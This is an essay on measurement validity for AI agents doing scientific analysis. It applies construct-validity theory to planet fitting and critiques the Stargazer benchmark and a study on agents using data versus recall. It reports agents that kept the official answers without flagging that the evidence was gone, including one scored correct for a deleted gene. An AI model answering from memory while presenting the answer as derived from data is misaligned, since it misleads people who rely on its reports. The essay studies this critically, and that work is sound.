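Noise can hide the pattern in the residuals even when there are enough measurements for the bias in a parameter to be significant. The standard errors in O'Hagan's table imply noise of 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.25, ignoring the friction raises the reduced chi-squared by about 3%, while chance alone moves it by about 15% with 91 measurements. The bias in the efficiency reaches three standard errors after about 14 measurements. Detecting the curvature at the same level would take roughly 260 measurements if an analyst suspected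 it and added a term for it, and about 15,000 if the analyst looked only at the overall chi-squared.

Some missing physics cannot be detected from the fit. Suppose the machine lost a tenth of its work at every level of effort. The measurements would then follow a straight line with slope 0.585, and the straight-line model would fit them to within the noise, however precise they were. This is because the loss has the same effect as a lower efficiency. Finding the error would require measuring the losses separately.

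## What construct validity asks of a scientific score

An evaluator who grades an agent's fit to real data usually cannot look up the true parameters. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they cannot check a questionnaire score against a person's actual level of anxiety. In the 1950s they worked out what evidence would justify treating such a score as a measure of anxiety, and critics of AI benchmarks now draw on that work.

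### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" for an attribute that people assume a test reflects. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure and a description of the study are enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety needs other evidence to answer the suggestion that it measures academic ambition instead. If the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

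The same score can support one interpretation and not another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, also treats validity as a property of what a score means, not of the test. Whether the RMS residual is valid therefore depends on how it is interpreted. It is trivially valid as a measure of how close a curve passes to 75 velocities, but interpreting it as a measure of parameter recovery requires separate evidence.

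Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears, which they call a nomological network. A planet's orbital period appears in more laws than anxiety does, and those laws are more exact. Together with the star's mass, the period determines the size of the orbit, and if the orbit is edge-on, the period also determines the dates on which the planet crosses the star. Physical parameters are therefore easier to validate than psychological traits, so an evaluator has less excuse for checking only the residual. A failed check still needs interpreting, because if the planet does not cross its star on the predicted date, the period may be wrong or the orbit may not be edge-on.

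A check on a result adds more when it uses a different method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible. An agent that restarts its optimizer ten times and gets a period of 40 days each time has shown reliability. A second agent that fits the same model to the same velocities adds little more. The Spitzer observation of GJ 436 was convergent evidence of validity because it timed the planet's passage behind its star instead of measuring Doppler shifts.

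Campbell and Fiske also ask for discriminant evidence that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of something else. They cite a study of animals' drives in which hunger measured on an activity wheel correlated 0.87 with thirst measured on the same wheel, but only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. The wheel scores evidently depended heavily on the wheel. Chi-squared similarly is partly a measure of how flexible the model is, because it falls with each planet added to the model, real or not, as with GJ 581.

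Sometimes the mathematics of a score is enough to rule out an interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl mention tests of "empathy" that scored how well a judge predicted another person's answers. Mathematical analysis showed that these scores also depended on how the judge perceived people in general. The degeneracies in the previous section are evidence of this kind, since they show without an experiment that chi-squared cannot determine the Hubble constant from supernovae alone.

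Messick divides the ways a score can mislead into two kinds. In construct underrepresentation, the score covers too little of what it should measure. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give an example from battery research, where accurate predictions of a material's conductivity do not show that an agent can take a candidate through synthesis and testing. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score depends on things unrelated to the construct. These can make a test too hard, as when a history exam requires unusually good reading, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. An agent that remembers the published period of a famous planet has the same advantage.

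### From a low residual to recovered parameters

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) turns these ideas into a procedure. The evaluator writes out each inference between the score and the conclusion, finds the assumption behind it, and concentrates on the most doubtful assumptions. Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to decide which students need a remedial course before calculus. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra and that the test measures algebra skills. It also assumes that the remedial course works, which is easy to miss because it isn't about the test. Kane regards such hidden assumptions as particularly troublesome.

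The agent in the earlier example fits one planet to 75 velocities and gets an RMS residual equal to the noise. Concluding from this fit that the agent recovered the parameters takes at least six inferences.

| Inference | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The residuals are no larger than the noise | The error bars are right, and the fit did not set them | A fitted jitter term that has grown to cover a missing planet |
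| The model captures how the star moves | The model could not have matched almost any velocities | A sine wave of unlimited frequency |
| No very different values fit as well | The data identify the parameters, and the search found the best fit | One eccentric planet or two circular ones |
| The best-fitting values are the true ones | The model omits no physics that a change in the parameters can imitate | The straight-line model of a machine with friction |
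| The reported quantity is the one the reader wants | Agent and reader mean the same thing by its name | A "mass" that is really $m\sin i$ |
| The agent recovered the values | It worked them out from the data | A period remembered from a published paper |

The residual is evidence mainly about the top row. Which other rows matter depends on what the reader needs. An astronomer who wants this planet's period can use a correct value even if the agent remembered it, but a remembered value doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the agent with a newly observed star.

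A long argument can be weak even when each step looks fairly safe. If each of the six assumptions had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only 53% of the time. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies the same multiplication to agent benchmarks. If a benchmark loses 30% of its validity from generated tasks, 20% from simulated users and 25% from a judge's scoring, it keeps at most 42%. Caban rightly calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, since nobody can reliably measure those percentages and the failures are often related. For example, a planet missing from the model can both inflate the jitter and bias another planet's eccentricity.

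### Parameter error needs an argument too

An evaluator who knows the true values can compare them with the reported ones and skip most of the table. But the result is still a score, and its meaning depends on the tolerance, the list of parameters and the reference values.

Suppose a planet's true orbital period is 40 days and the evaluator accepts any answer within 1%. An answer of 40.4 days passes. After 50 orbits, or about five and a half years, predictions based on that answer are off by 20 days, which puts the planet on the wrong side of its star. If the agent also reported a standard error of 0.1 days, its answer is four standard errors from the true value.

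For the semi-amplitude, the same 1% tolerance would be far too strict. With 75 well-spread velocities, each good to 1 metre per second, even a perfect analysis leaves an uncertainty of about $\sqrt{2/75} \approx 0.16$ metres per second. If the true value is 3 metres per second, a 1% tolerance allows an error of only 0.03 metres per second, and a perfect analysis would pass about one time in seven. The failures would reflect noise in the data, not the agent's ability. A tolerance has to allow for the precision the data can support as well as the precision the reader needs, and sometimes no tolerance satisfies both.

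The choice of parameters can hide an error. Suppose an evaluator grades only the main planet's period, semi-amplitude and eccentricity, and accepts an eccentricity within 0.1 of the truth. In the previous section's example, one planet with an eccentricity of 0.05 and two planets on circular orbits would both pass, even though one of those answers contains an extra planet. The evaluator could fix this by also grading the number of planets. But an evaluator can also grade parameters that the data don't determine. In the model $\hat y = abx$, grading $a$ and $b$ separately would penalize an agent for correctly reporting that the data determine only their product.

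In a simulation, the evaluator chooses the reference values, so they are exact, but they are true only of the simulated system. For a real star, the reference is usually someone else's fit. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the standard may be no better than the test, and that a test can eventually replace its standard. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. An evaluator who relied on the original one-planet solution for GJ 876 would have marked an agent wrong for finding both planets.

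Biology benchmarks have the same problem. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, identified 22 questions in the BAISBench benchmark that a simple statistic on the supplied data could settle. The data did not support the official answer for four of them, and in one case the answer was a gene missing from the files.

### When prediction is the goal

One can object that nobody needs this distinction. Cronbach and Meehl quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who wrote that claiming a test measures anything beyond its criterion "is pure speculation". On the same view, a physical parameter is a setting in a device for making predictions. If two settings predict everything anyone will observe equally well, there is no point in asking which is true. Breiman held that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism, so even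 someone who wants an explanation should first ask how well a model predicts.

Shmueli adds the statistical argument that a wrong model can predict better than a right one. Suppose a second, Earth-like planet orbits the agent's star in a circular orbit with a known period and a semi-amplitude $K$ of 0.09 metres per second. Leaving it out of the model adds $K^2/2 \approx 0.004$ to the mean squared error of a forecast. Including it means estimating an amplitude and a phase from $N = 75$ velocities with noise $\sigma$, and the errors in those estimates add about $2\sigma^2/N \approx 0.027$. The false model without the planet therefore makes better forecasts on average, so an agent rewarded for prediction should leave the planet out.

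Validity theorists accept part of this. Messick notes that when a test is used only to predict a later performance that requires good reading, reading skill is a legitimate influence on the score. Likewise, when the task is to forecast hospital admissions, predictive accuracy is the construct the score should measure.

The objection is much weaker when people don't know in advance which predictions they will need. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has measured how well the test predicts. Engineers are in the same position. True parameters start to matter when someone changes the system or makes a different kind of observation. Within the measured range, the straight-line model of the machine with friction predicts best with the wrong efficiency, but if an engineer then eliminates the friction, that efficiency predicts 13% too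 little work. The eccentric planet and the circular pair predict nearly the same velocities, but only the pair includes an inner planet that might pass in front of the star.

Roberts and Pashler argue that a good fit counts as evidence only if the model could have failed to fit. They found no theory in psychology that rested mainly on good fits and had led to demonstrable progress. Bayes' rule shows why a good fit is weak evidence when a wrong model would probably fit well too. Suppose a reader gives a one-planet model a 50% chance of being right. If a right model would fit well 95% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time, a good fit raises that probability only to 51%. If a wrong model would fit well only 5% of the time, the same fit raises it to 95%.

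Breiman would have agreed that a close fit to the data already in hand proves little. Predicting new data gives a model a real chance to fail, which is much of what Roberts and Pashler ask for. But such a test may not resolve a degeneracy like the one between a single planet on an eccentric orbit and two planets on circular orbits. Predictive accuracy is therefore the right standard for a forecast, but an orbital period is a claim about the planet, and a report that gives one should provide evidence for it.

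### What audits of AI benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in 2025. According to the summary of the review in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability in question or no definition, and slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. The review shows that readers often cannot tell whether a benchmark is good. Branford and Kraft's conclusion that many benchmarks are "largely useless" goes too far, because a test can be good even if its makers never justified it. Definitions are also less of a problem for physical parameters, since physicists agree on what an orbital period is, while nobody has settled what "reasoning" is.

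Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the count does not estimate how common the omission is. Reporting agreement would not establish validity, because graders can agree perfectly about results that a faulty simulation has distorted. Caban also cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. By Roberts and Pashler's standard, passing one of those tasks is weak evidence of ability.

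Such reviews examine what benchmark makers wrote, whereas Zhang and Li ran an experiment to test whether correct answers depended on the data. They argue that a score is evidence that an agent used its data only if it depends on the data supplied, separates analysis from recall, and rewards the appropriate response when the evidence changes. Their main test used the 18 remaining BAISBench questions, which are multiple-choice and concern gene activity measured in individual cells.

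For each question, they made edited copies of the data files. In one copy they only shuffled and renamed items, leaving the evidence intact. In another they removed the evidence for the official answer, and in another they reversed the evidence so that it favoured a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked. The same agent then analysed every copy without web access. In a separate condition, it received the question and some background but no data.

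One benchmark question is which gene marks a certain type of cell in the hamstring tendon, and the answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the files, one agent noticed that it was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks.

Across the 18 questions, agents running three Claude models scored 95% with the data and 83% without. This does not mean that they ignored the data on 83% of the questions, because an agent can know an answer and also derive it. Nor can a grader settle the matter by reading a single run. Two agents could run the same code and write the same explanation on the original data, yet respond differently once the evidence changes. Zhang and Li therefore combined the runs into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy:

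$$\mathrm{EGA} = \Pr\left[\,a = c \ \text{ and }\ (a_{\rm removed}\neq a \ \text{ or the agent flags the gap}) \ \text{ and }\ a_{\rm reversed} = c'\,\right].$$

Here $a$ is the agent's answer on the original data, $c$ is the official answer and $c'$ is the answer that the reversed data support. The Claude agents scored 41%. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the available credit. After they reversed it, the agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%. Shuffling and renaming changed answers no more often than running the agent again did, so chance does not explain these figures. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 56%, though part of its lead on the second measure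 came from changing answers without saying that evidence was missing.

Keeping the old answer is not always a mistake, since a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology. But most of the runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict, and even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, agents followed them only 67% of the time. For ten questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. Agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Evidently they could do the analysis, but with the real gene names they had often relied on what they already knew instead.

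Language-model judges that read a condensed record of each run still gave lower marks to agents that followed the reversed evidence, because they graded against the official answer. After Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the official answer was not enough, they mostly gave higher marks to the agents that followed the evidence.

The 41% figure should not be applied to reports of physical parameters. It comes from 18 questions, and multiple choice lets an agent find the answer by elimination, which is rarely possible with an orbital period. Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems that had numerical answers and gave an agent little to recall. On these problems, answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other, but many were inaccurate. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time on the original data, and Haiku never passed. Recall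 is probably a greater danger for a well-known star than for a simulated one.

An agent's estimate can also follow the data and still be wrong. If an agent fits the straight-line model to the machine with friction, and an evaluator secretly multiplies every measurement of work by 1.1, the true efficiency for the altered data is 0.715. The agent's estimate rises from 0.566 to 0.623, exactly in proportion, so it passes any test of whether the answer follows the evidence. The estimate is still 13% too low, and measuring that error requires knowing the true efficiency.

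## Planet-finding tasks with known answers

Stargazer, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 100 tasks with simulated stars and 20 with real ones, and it grades the fit and the planets separately. On the hardest simulated stars, the agents usually passed on the fit but almost never on the planets. The fit test was not very demanding, which limits what this result shows about goodness of fit.

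### The tasks

A random seed determines everything about a simulated star. The program draws one to four planets, with periods between 2 and 300 days and masses between 0.01 and 1 times Jupiter's. It simulates 30 to 100 measurements at irregular times, with noise of roughly 0.5 to 5 metres per second. About 40% of the stars also vary in a way that imitates activity on a rotating surface. The program inserts planets with period ratios near 2:1, 3:2 or 5:3 a quarter of the time. These planets are hard to tell apart, and a 2:1 pair can also look like one eccentric planet. New seeds give new stars, so the makers can always produce tasks that no language model has seen.

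The measurements cover only two to four orbits of the innermost planet, so an outer planet may not complete even one. Liu and colleagues removed tasks whose data could not determine the planets, but they do not say what test they used.

The simulated tasks are divided into 20 Easy, 40 Medium and 40 Hard ones by a score that adds points for more planets, weaker signals, near-resonances, fewer measurements, poorer coverage and correlated noise. Pass rates fell from tier to tier, which the paper takes as confirming the tiers' construct validity. That argument is partly circular, because the points and cutoffs had been adjusted until pass rates in pilot runs fell as difficulty rose.

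An agent receives the times, velocities, measurement uncertainties and the star's mass. It writes and runs Python code, then submits a list of planets. It can submit up to 3 times on Easy tasks, 5 on Medium and 10 on Hard, and after each submission it learns which of four criteria it passed. Only the best submission counts. A Hard run is limited to 25 minutes and 900,000 tokens (units of text).

This is much more help than an astronomer gets, since astronomers have no answer key to check their number of planets against. With at most four planets and ten submissions, an agent could find the right number by elimination.

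### The four criteria

Two criteria concern the fit. With $\tilde\sigma$ for the median measurement uncertainty, they are

$$\mathrm{RMS} \le 1.5\,\tilde\sigma, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{BIC}_{\rm flat} - \mathrm{BIC}_{\rm model}}{N} > 0.$$

The second compares the agent's model with a flat line, which represents a star with no planets. The model has $k = 5n_{\rm planets} + n_{\rm instruments}$ parameters, five for each planet and a zero point for each instrument.

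The other two criteria concern the planets. The grading program pairs each submitted planet $j$ with a true planet $i$ so that the pairs are as close as possible, using the distance

$$d_{ij} = 4\,\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(v_i - v_j)}{K_i} + \left|\ln\frac{P_j}{P_i}\right| + \frac12\left|\ln\frac{K_j}{K_i}\right| + \frac12\,|e_j - e_i|.$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the velocity curves that the two planets would produce on their own. The program discards pairs with a distance above 5 and computes a match score from the rest,

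$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\rm pairs}}\sum_{\rm pairs} e^{-d_{ij}} - 0.25\,\left|n_{\rm true} - n_{\rm submitted}\right|.$$

The match criterion is $S \ge 0.8$, and the count criterion is $n_{\rm submitted} = n_{\rm true}$. An agent solves a task only if a single submission meets all four criteria.

A score of 0.8 corresponds to an average distance of 0.22, most of which comes from the velocity curves. For a planet on a circular orbit, if everything else is correct, this limit allows an error of about 7% in the semi-amplitude or about one eightieth of an orbit in the timing.

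### Pass rates

Liu and colleagues ran eight language models three times on every task, along with two conventional programs. The table's first three columns of figures show the percentage of tasks solved. Among Hard runs with at least one submission, the last three show the percentage that met each criterion.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard: RMS | Hard: match | Hard: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
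| GPT-5.3-codex | 80.0 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.7 | 33.6 | 2.5 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 71.7 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 86.7 | 3.1 | 58.2 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 68.3 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 96.6 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 5.8 | 90.5 | 11.9 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 40.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 62.3 | 0.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 26.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 71.2 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 0.8 | 64.2 | 1.9 | 35.8 |
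| Classical pipeline | 95.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | – | – | – |
| Nested sampling | 95.0 | 32.5 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

No model solved more than 6% of the Hard tasks. The failures include both runs that finished without a solution and runs that reached the time or token limit first, as most Hard runs did. The match column is better evidence about how well the agents recovered the planets, and its results are just as poor for every model except GPT-5.3-codex, which has percentages that would fit a total of only three, six or nine runs. The figures are also not entirely consistent, since GPT-5-mini solved 2.5% of Hard tasks according to one column but never met the match criterion according to another.

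The language models date from early 2026 or before. Liu and colleagues list only the same eight on the project's web page, so the pass rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

One conventional program, the classical pipeline, finds the strongest periodic signal, fits an orbit, and adds further planets only while each one lowers the BIC by more than 10. The other, nested sampling, compares how probable the data are under models with different numbers of planets. Both programs beat every agent on Easy tasks but solved almost no Hard ones, where they rarely found a second planet, so poor recovery on Hard tasks is not unique to language models.

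### Written advice helped two models a lot

Liu and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write instructions based on successful Easy runs. These "skills" covered how to avoid false periods, search the whole parameter range, look for further planets in the residuals, and submit an early answer before improving it. Four of the eight models received them.

GPT-5.3-codex's solve rate on Hard tasks rose from 4.2% to 25.6%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's rose from 5.0% to 16.7%. Both also gained more than 20 percentage points on Medium tasks. GPT-5-mini stayed at 2.5% on Hard tasks, and Qwen-3.5-Plus fell to zero. Over three runs, Gemini solved 14 of the 40 Hard tasks (35%) at least once, so at least those 14 contain enough information for a solution.

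Liu and colleagues conclude that the skills made agents more efficient without improving their physical reasoning. This explanation fits GPT-5.3-codex better than Gemini. On Hard tasks, GPT-5.3-codex's share of runs with a submission rose from 7.5% to 48.3%, while its match rate, which covers only those runs, stayed at around a third. Gemini's match rate rose from 39% to 82% on Medium tasks and from about 6% to 32% on Hard ones, so its submissions were better as well as more frequent. Liu and colleagues note that Gemini's runs over budget fell by exactly as much as its finished runs rose, but the two changes have to be equal because every run is one or the other. Efficiency may also have contributed to Gemini's higher match rate, since an agent that wastes less of its budget has more left for finding a second planet.

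### One success and one failure

In the success that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-5.2 worked from 75 velocity measurements of a star whose two planets have orbital periods of 31.2 and 117.6 days. The measurements spanned only 106.7 days, less than one orbit of the outer planet, and the noise was 1.05 metres per second. The strongest signal initially appeared at a period of 105 days. When the agent fitted a single planet, the fitted period reached 300 days, the longest its search allowed, and the RMS residual was 9.16 metres per second.

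The agent took this as a sign that something was wrong and searched the residuals, where it found a strong signal at 31 days. Fitting both planets together corrected the outer period to 116.6 days and reduced the RMS to 1.13. The first submission passed with a match score of 0.93.

GPT-5-mini failed a Hard task with 43 velocities, noise of 0.93 metres per second, and planets with periods of 76, 112 and 167 days. This agent also searched the residuals of a one-planet fit and found a second signal. Its two-planet model had periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days and an RMS of 1.08, below the limit of 1.4.

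The agent's first two submissions failed because of formatting mistakes. The third had the right format and passed both fit criteria, but its match score was −0.008 and its planet count was wrong. The agent then resubmitted the same answer several times, made small changes, and tried a single planet, but never tried three. It used 730,000 tokens, compared with 68,000 in the successful run.

The agent reported periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days, so it evidently found two of the three planets and missed the one at 76 days. One reported period is within 0.3% of a true period and the other within 1.5%. For comparison, the outer period in the successful run was off by 0.9%. Liu and colleagues call the two periods "alias periods", meaning false periods that arise from the timing of the observations or from combinations of the real signals, but the numbers do not support this. The differences between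 the true frequencies correspond to periods of about 140, 236 and 340 days, far from those the agent reported.

Its match score was still very low because the velocity curves were wrong, and the periods add almost nothing to the distance. A score of −0.008 means that the curves differed from the true ones by up to about half their size, so the two fitted planets had probably absorbed much of the missing planet's signal. This was easy because the generator's rule limited the data to a span of at most 304 days, and signals with periods of 112 and 167 days take 340 days to drift apart by one full cycle.

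### A lenient fit test

The residuals in the failed run were small but not small enough. If every measurement had an uncertainty of 0.93, then

$$\chi^2 \approx 43\left(\frac{1.08}{0.93}\right)^2 \approx 58.$$

The fit has 11 parameters, which leaves 32 degrees of freedom by the usual count. Noise alone would produce a chi-squared this large about one time in 300. The benchmark's RMS limit would have allowed a chi-squared of 97, which noise alone would produce about one time in 50 million.

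An ordinary model comparison would also have favoured a third planet. After refitting its 16 parameters, the true model should have a chi-squared of about $43 - 16 = 27$, an improvement of 31. The BIC penalty for five more parameters is $5\ln 43 \approx 19$, which leaves a margin of about 12 in favour of the third planet. This average margin is above the classical pipeline's threshold of 10, though noise could shrink it in a particular dataset.

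The benchmark's own BIC criterion compares each submission only with a flat line, which between 85% and 100% of submitted Hard runs beat. In the successful run, the one-planet fit with a period of 300 days left residuals nearly nine times the noise, yet it would have beaten the flat line by about 440 BIC units per measurement, compared with 513 for the correct answer.

The written skills have a similar weakness in their stopping rule, which is to add no more planets once the RMS of the residuals falls below twice the noise. With 75 measurements, a model could meet this rule while missing a planet whose semi-amplitude is 2.4 times the noise and about 15 times its own uncertainty. In the failed run, the RMS was 1.16 times the noise, so an agent following the rule would have stopped at two planets.

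Stricter tests also reject some correct solutions. The correct solution in the successful run has a chi-squared of about 86 for 64 degrees of freedom, and a value at least that high occurs by chance about once in 30 times. A test at the 5% level would have rejected both this solution and the failed one, while a test at the 1% level would have rejected only the failed one.

### Problems with the match score

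Under the formula that Liu and colleagues print, every submission that passes on match also passes on count, although they write that a submission can pass either one and fail the other. One planet too many or too few lowers the match score by 0.25, to at most 0.75, and the threshold is 0.8. A submission can still pass on count and fail on match. In all the published results, the match rate is never higher than the count rate. The benchmark therefore has one real test of the planets, the match, and the count is a preliminary step. Liu and colleagues average the two rates into a single "physical" rate in a figure, which makes recovery look better than it was.

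The score can also be too high. Suppose a star has two planets, and an agent finds one exactly but reports the other with the right semi-amplitude and twice the true period. The distance for the second pair is about 4.7, and the match score is about 0.5. If the reported period is three times the true one, the distance rises to 5.1, the program discards the pair, and the score becomes 1. The larger error turns a fail into a pass, provided that the residuals are still within the limit. Liu and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of true planets instead, which would remove the problem, but they kept the original formula because they judged such cases rare.

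For weak signals, the threshold is very strict. Even a perfect analysis has some error from noise, and fitting five parameters per planet gives each velocity curve an expected error of about $\sigma\sqrt{5/N}$. To keep the average distance below 0.22, a planet needs

$$\frac{K}{\sigma}\sqrt N \gtrsim 40.$$

With 50 measurements, the semi-amplitude has to be nearly six times the noise. Human experts detect much weaker signals. *State of the Field* (2016) describes a contest in which teams searched 14 datasets for 48 planetary signals of 0.16 to 5.85 metres per second. *Radial-Velocity Fitting Challenge* (2016) puts the same ratio at about 7.5 for confident detections and reports that one team found some planets with ratios as low as 5 without announcing any false ones. Detecting a planet is easier than measuring its orbit precisely, but an agent could find a planet that any of these teams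 would have announced and still fail on match.

Noise probably does not explain most of the failures. Liu and colleagues report that most submissions scored either above 0.9 or below 0.5, whereas a careful analysis of a moderately weak signal would tend to score in between. Moving the threshold by 10% in either direction changed pass rates by at most five percentage points.

### The real stars

No model solved any of the 20 archival tasks in three runs. Every submission beat the flat line, 40% passed on RMS, 27% had the right number of planets, and none passed on match. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence of a gap between agents and human researchers, because astronomers had already solved all 20 systems "under the same condition". There are several reasons to doubt that comparison.

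The agents did not always have the same data as the published analyses. For the star HD 215152, Delisle, Ségransan and colleagues (2018), in *The HARPS search for southern extra-solar planets*, used a separate measure of the star's magnetic activity. Without it, the strongest signal in the velocities was a false one with a period near 3,000 days. The agents received only the velocities, their uncertainties, instrument labels and the star's mass.

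The reference answer for that star is also doubtful. The benchmark cites a paper by Delisle and colleagues, who found four planets in 373 velocities. It uses the same number of velocities but gives the true number of planets as two, which is also what an earlier analysis of 171 velocities had found. An agent that reproduced the cited result would fail on count and could score at most 0.5 on match.

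HD 37124 has a similar discrepancy. The benchmark lists two planets and cites a 2005 paper by Vogt and colleagues, but according to *A Survey of Multiple Planet Systems* (2009), that paper reported a third, with an ambiguous period. Two other tasks use the same 190 velocities of HD 10180, for which *The HARPS search for southern extra-solar planets* (Lovis, Ségransan and colleagues, 2010) reported up to seven planets. The expected answer is five planets in one task and seven in the other, so an agent that gives the same answer to the same data must fail at least one.

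The RMS limit may be too strict for some real stars, because it depends only on the reported measurement uncertainties. *Stellar activity of planetary host star HD 189733* (2008) cites a velocity noise of 12 metres per second from that star's surface. If the median reported uncertainty is below 8 metres per second, a model with exactly the right planet would probably fail.

GJ 876 is the benchmark's clearest case of agents failing to recognize a model discrepancy. Its four planets pull on one another so strongly that adding up separate orbits doesn't describe the star's motion, and Liu and colleagues kept it in the benchmark to see whether agents would notice. Several agents remarked on a persistent signal near 30 days, and some suggested that the planets might be interacting. None concluded that the type of model was wrong, and they kept adding and adjusting separate orbits.

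### The wrong amplitudes for HD 69830

The agents came closest on HD 69830, a star with three planets about as massive as Neptune. GPT-5.2 reported periods of 8.666, 31.559 and 197.33 days, in line with the published values. But it overestimated the semi-amplitudes, reporting 8.30, 7.23 and 2.87 metres per second when the published values are 3.51, 2.66 and 2.20. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave nearly the same wrong amplitudes. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 similarly overestimated all three, and GPT-5.3-codex reported 6.65, 7.82 and 3.42.

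These amplitudes are wrong for the real star. *Doppler Constraints on Planetary Companions to Nearby Sun-like Stars* (2023) adds 1,515 measurements to the original 74 and gives amplitudes of 3.4, 2.6 and 1.5. It also revises the outer planet's period to 201.4 days. The reference values for that planet are so out of date that the newer solution would score at most about 0.7 on match and fail the task.

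Several agents are unlikely to have made the same large error by chance, so they may have shared a faulty procedure, for example in how they treated eccentric orbits or converted between amplitude and mass. One wrong constant in the conversion alone would not explain GPT-5.2's errors, because it would multiply all three amplitudes by the same factor, and GPT-5.2's amplitudes are too large by factors of 2.4, 2.7 and 1.3.

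Alternatively, the data in the task file may differ from the published velocities, in which case the agents could have fitted them correctly. Gemini also reported about twice the published amplitude for HD 88133. The velocities of both stars came from the NASA Exoplanet Archive, which supplied only seven of the 20 datasets. This hints at a fault in converting the data, though two cases are weak evidence. However, Liu and colleagues refitted every system with standard software and obtained the published values. That check would have exposed a fault only if they ran it on the converted files.

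The residuals could help decide between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report them for these runs. In *An extrasolar planetary system with three Neptune-mass planets*, Lovis, Mayor and colleagues report velocities with a range of about 15 metres per second. GPT-5.2's inner planet alone would produce a range of 16.6. If the orbits are nearly circular, GPT-5.2's three amplitudes would leave an RMS residual of at least 4.7 metres per second on the published data, several times the measurement uncertainty. A submission like this could pass on RMS only if the velocities in the file differed from the published ones. If it failed, the agents had a bad fit as well as wrong amplitudes, and the case is not evidence about good fits.

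In the original discovery, a demanding fit test showed that a two-planet model was inadequate. Lovis and colleagues first fitted two planets and obtained an RMS of 1.57 metres per second. They rejected this model because its reduced chi-squared was 4.19 and its residuals repeated about every 200 days. Adding a third planet lowered reduced chi-squared to 1.20. They then ran a global search, which found the same solution. They also checked that the shapes of the star's spectral lines did not vary with any of the three periods, as they would if starspots had caused the signal.

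The archival results also include six stars with a single planet. Some have very strong signals, such as HD 217107, whose planet shifts the star's velocity by 140 metres per second. Agents that solve 70% or 80% of Easy simulated tasks should solve at least a few of these. Differing instrument zero points and irregular noise make real data harder to analyse, but a match rate of zero across eight models and three runs suggests that the tasks or the grading also need checking.

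### How much of the gap is due to the weak fit test

On Hard tasks, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 met the RMS criterion in 96.6% of submitted runs and the planet-count criterion in 10.3%. If the two rates describe the same submissions, at least 86% had an acceptable fit but the wrong number of planets. Where an agent reported too few planets, as in the GPT-5-mini trace, a stricter chi-squared test or a comparison with a model containing more planets might have exposed the error. Where it reported too many, a smaller residual would not help, but comparing the BIC with that of a model containing fewer planets could.

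Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2 found the right number of planets in nearly 60% of submitted runs but still rarely passed the match criterion. The same reasoning implies that at least 42% of Gemini's submissions and 38% of GPT-5.2's had an acceptable RMS and the right number of planets but wrong orbits, so a missing planet cannot explain these failures. Some may have been poor local solutions with residuals between 1 and 1.5 times the noise, which a stricter test could catch, while others may have fitted the data as well as the true solution.

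The published results are not enough to tell which failures came from a weak fit test and which came from a degeneracy. Distinguishing them would require the chi-squared of each failed submission and of a fit that starts from the true planets. The fit test was too weak if the submission fits clearly worse, and the cause is a degeneracy if both fit equally well.

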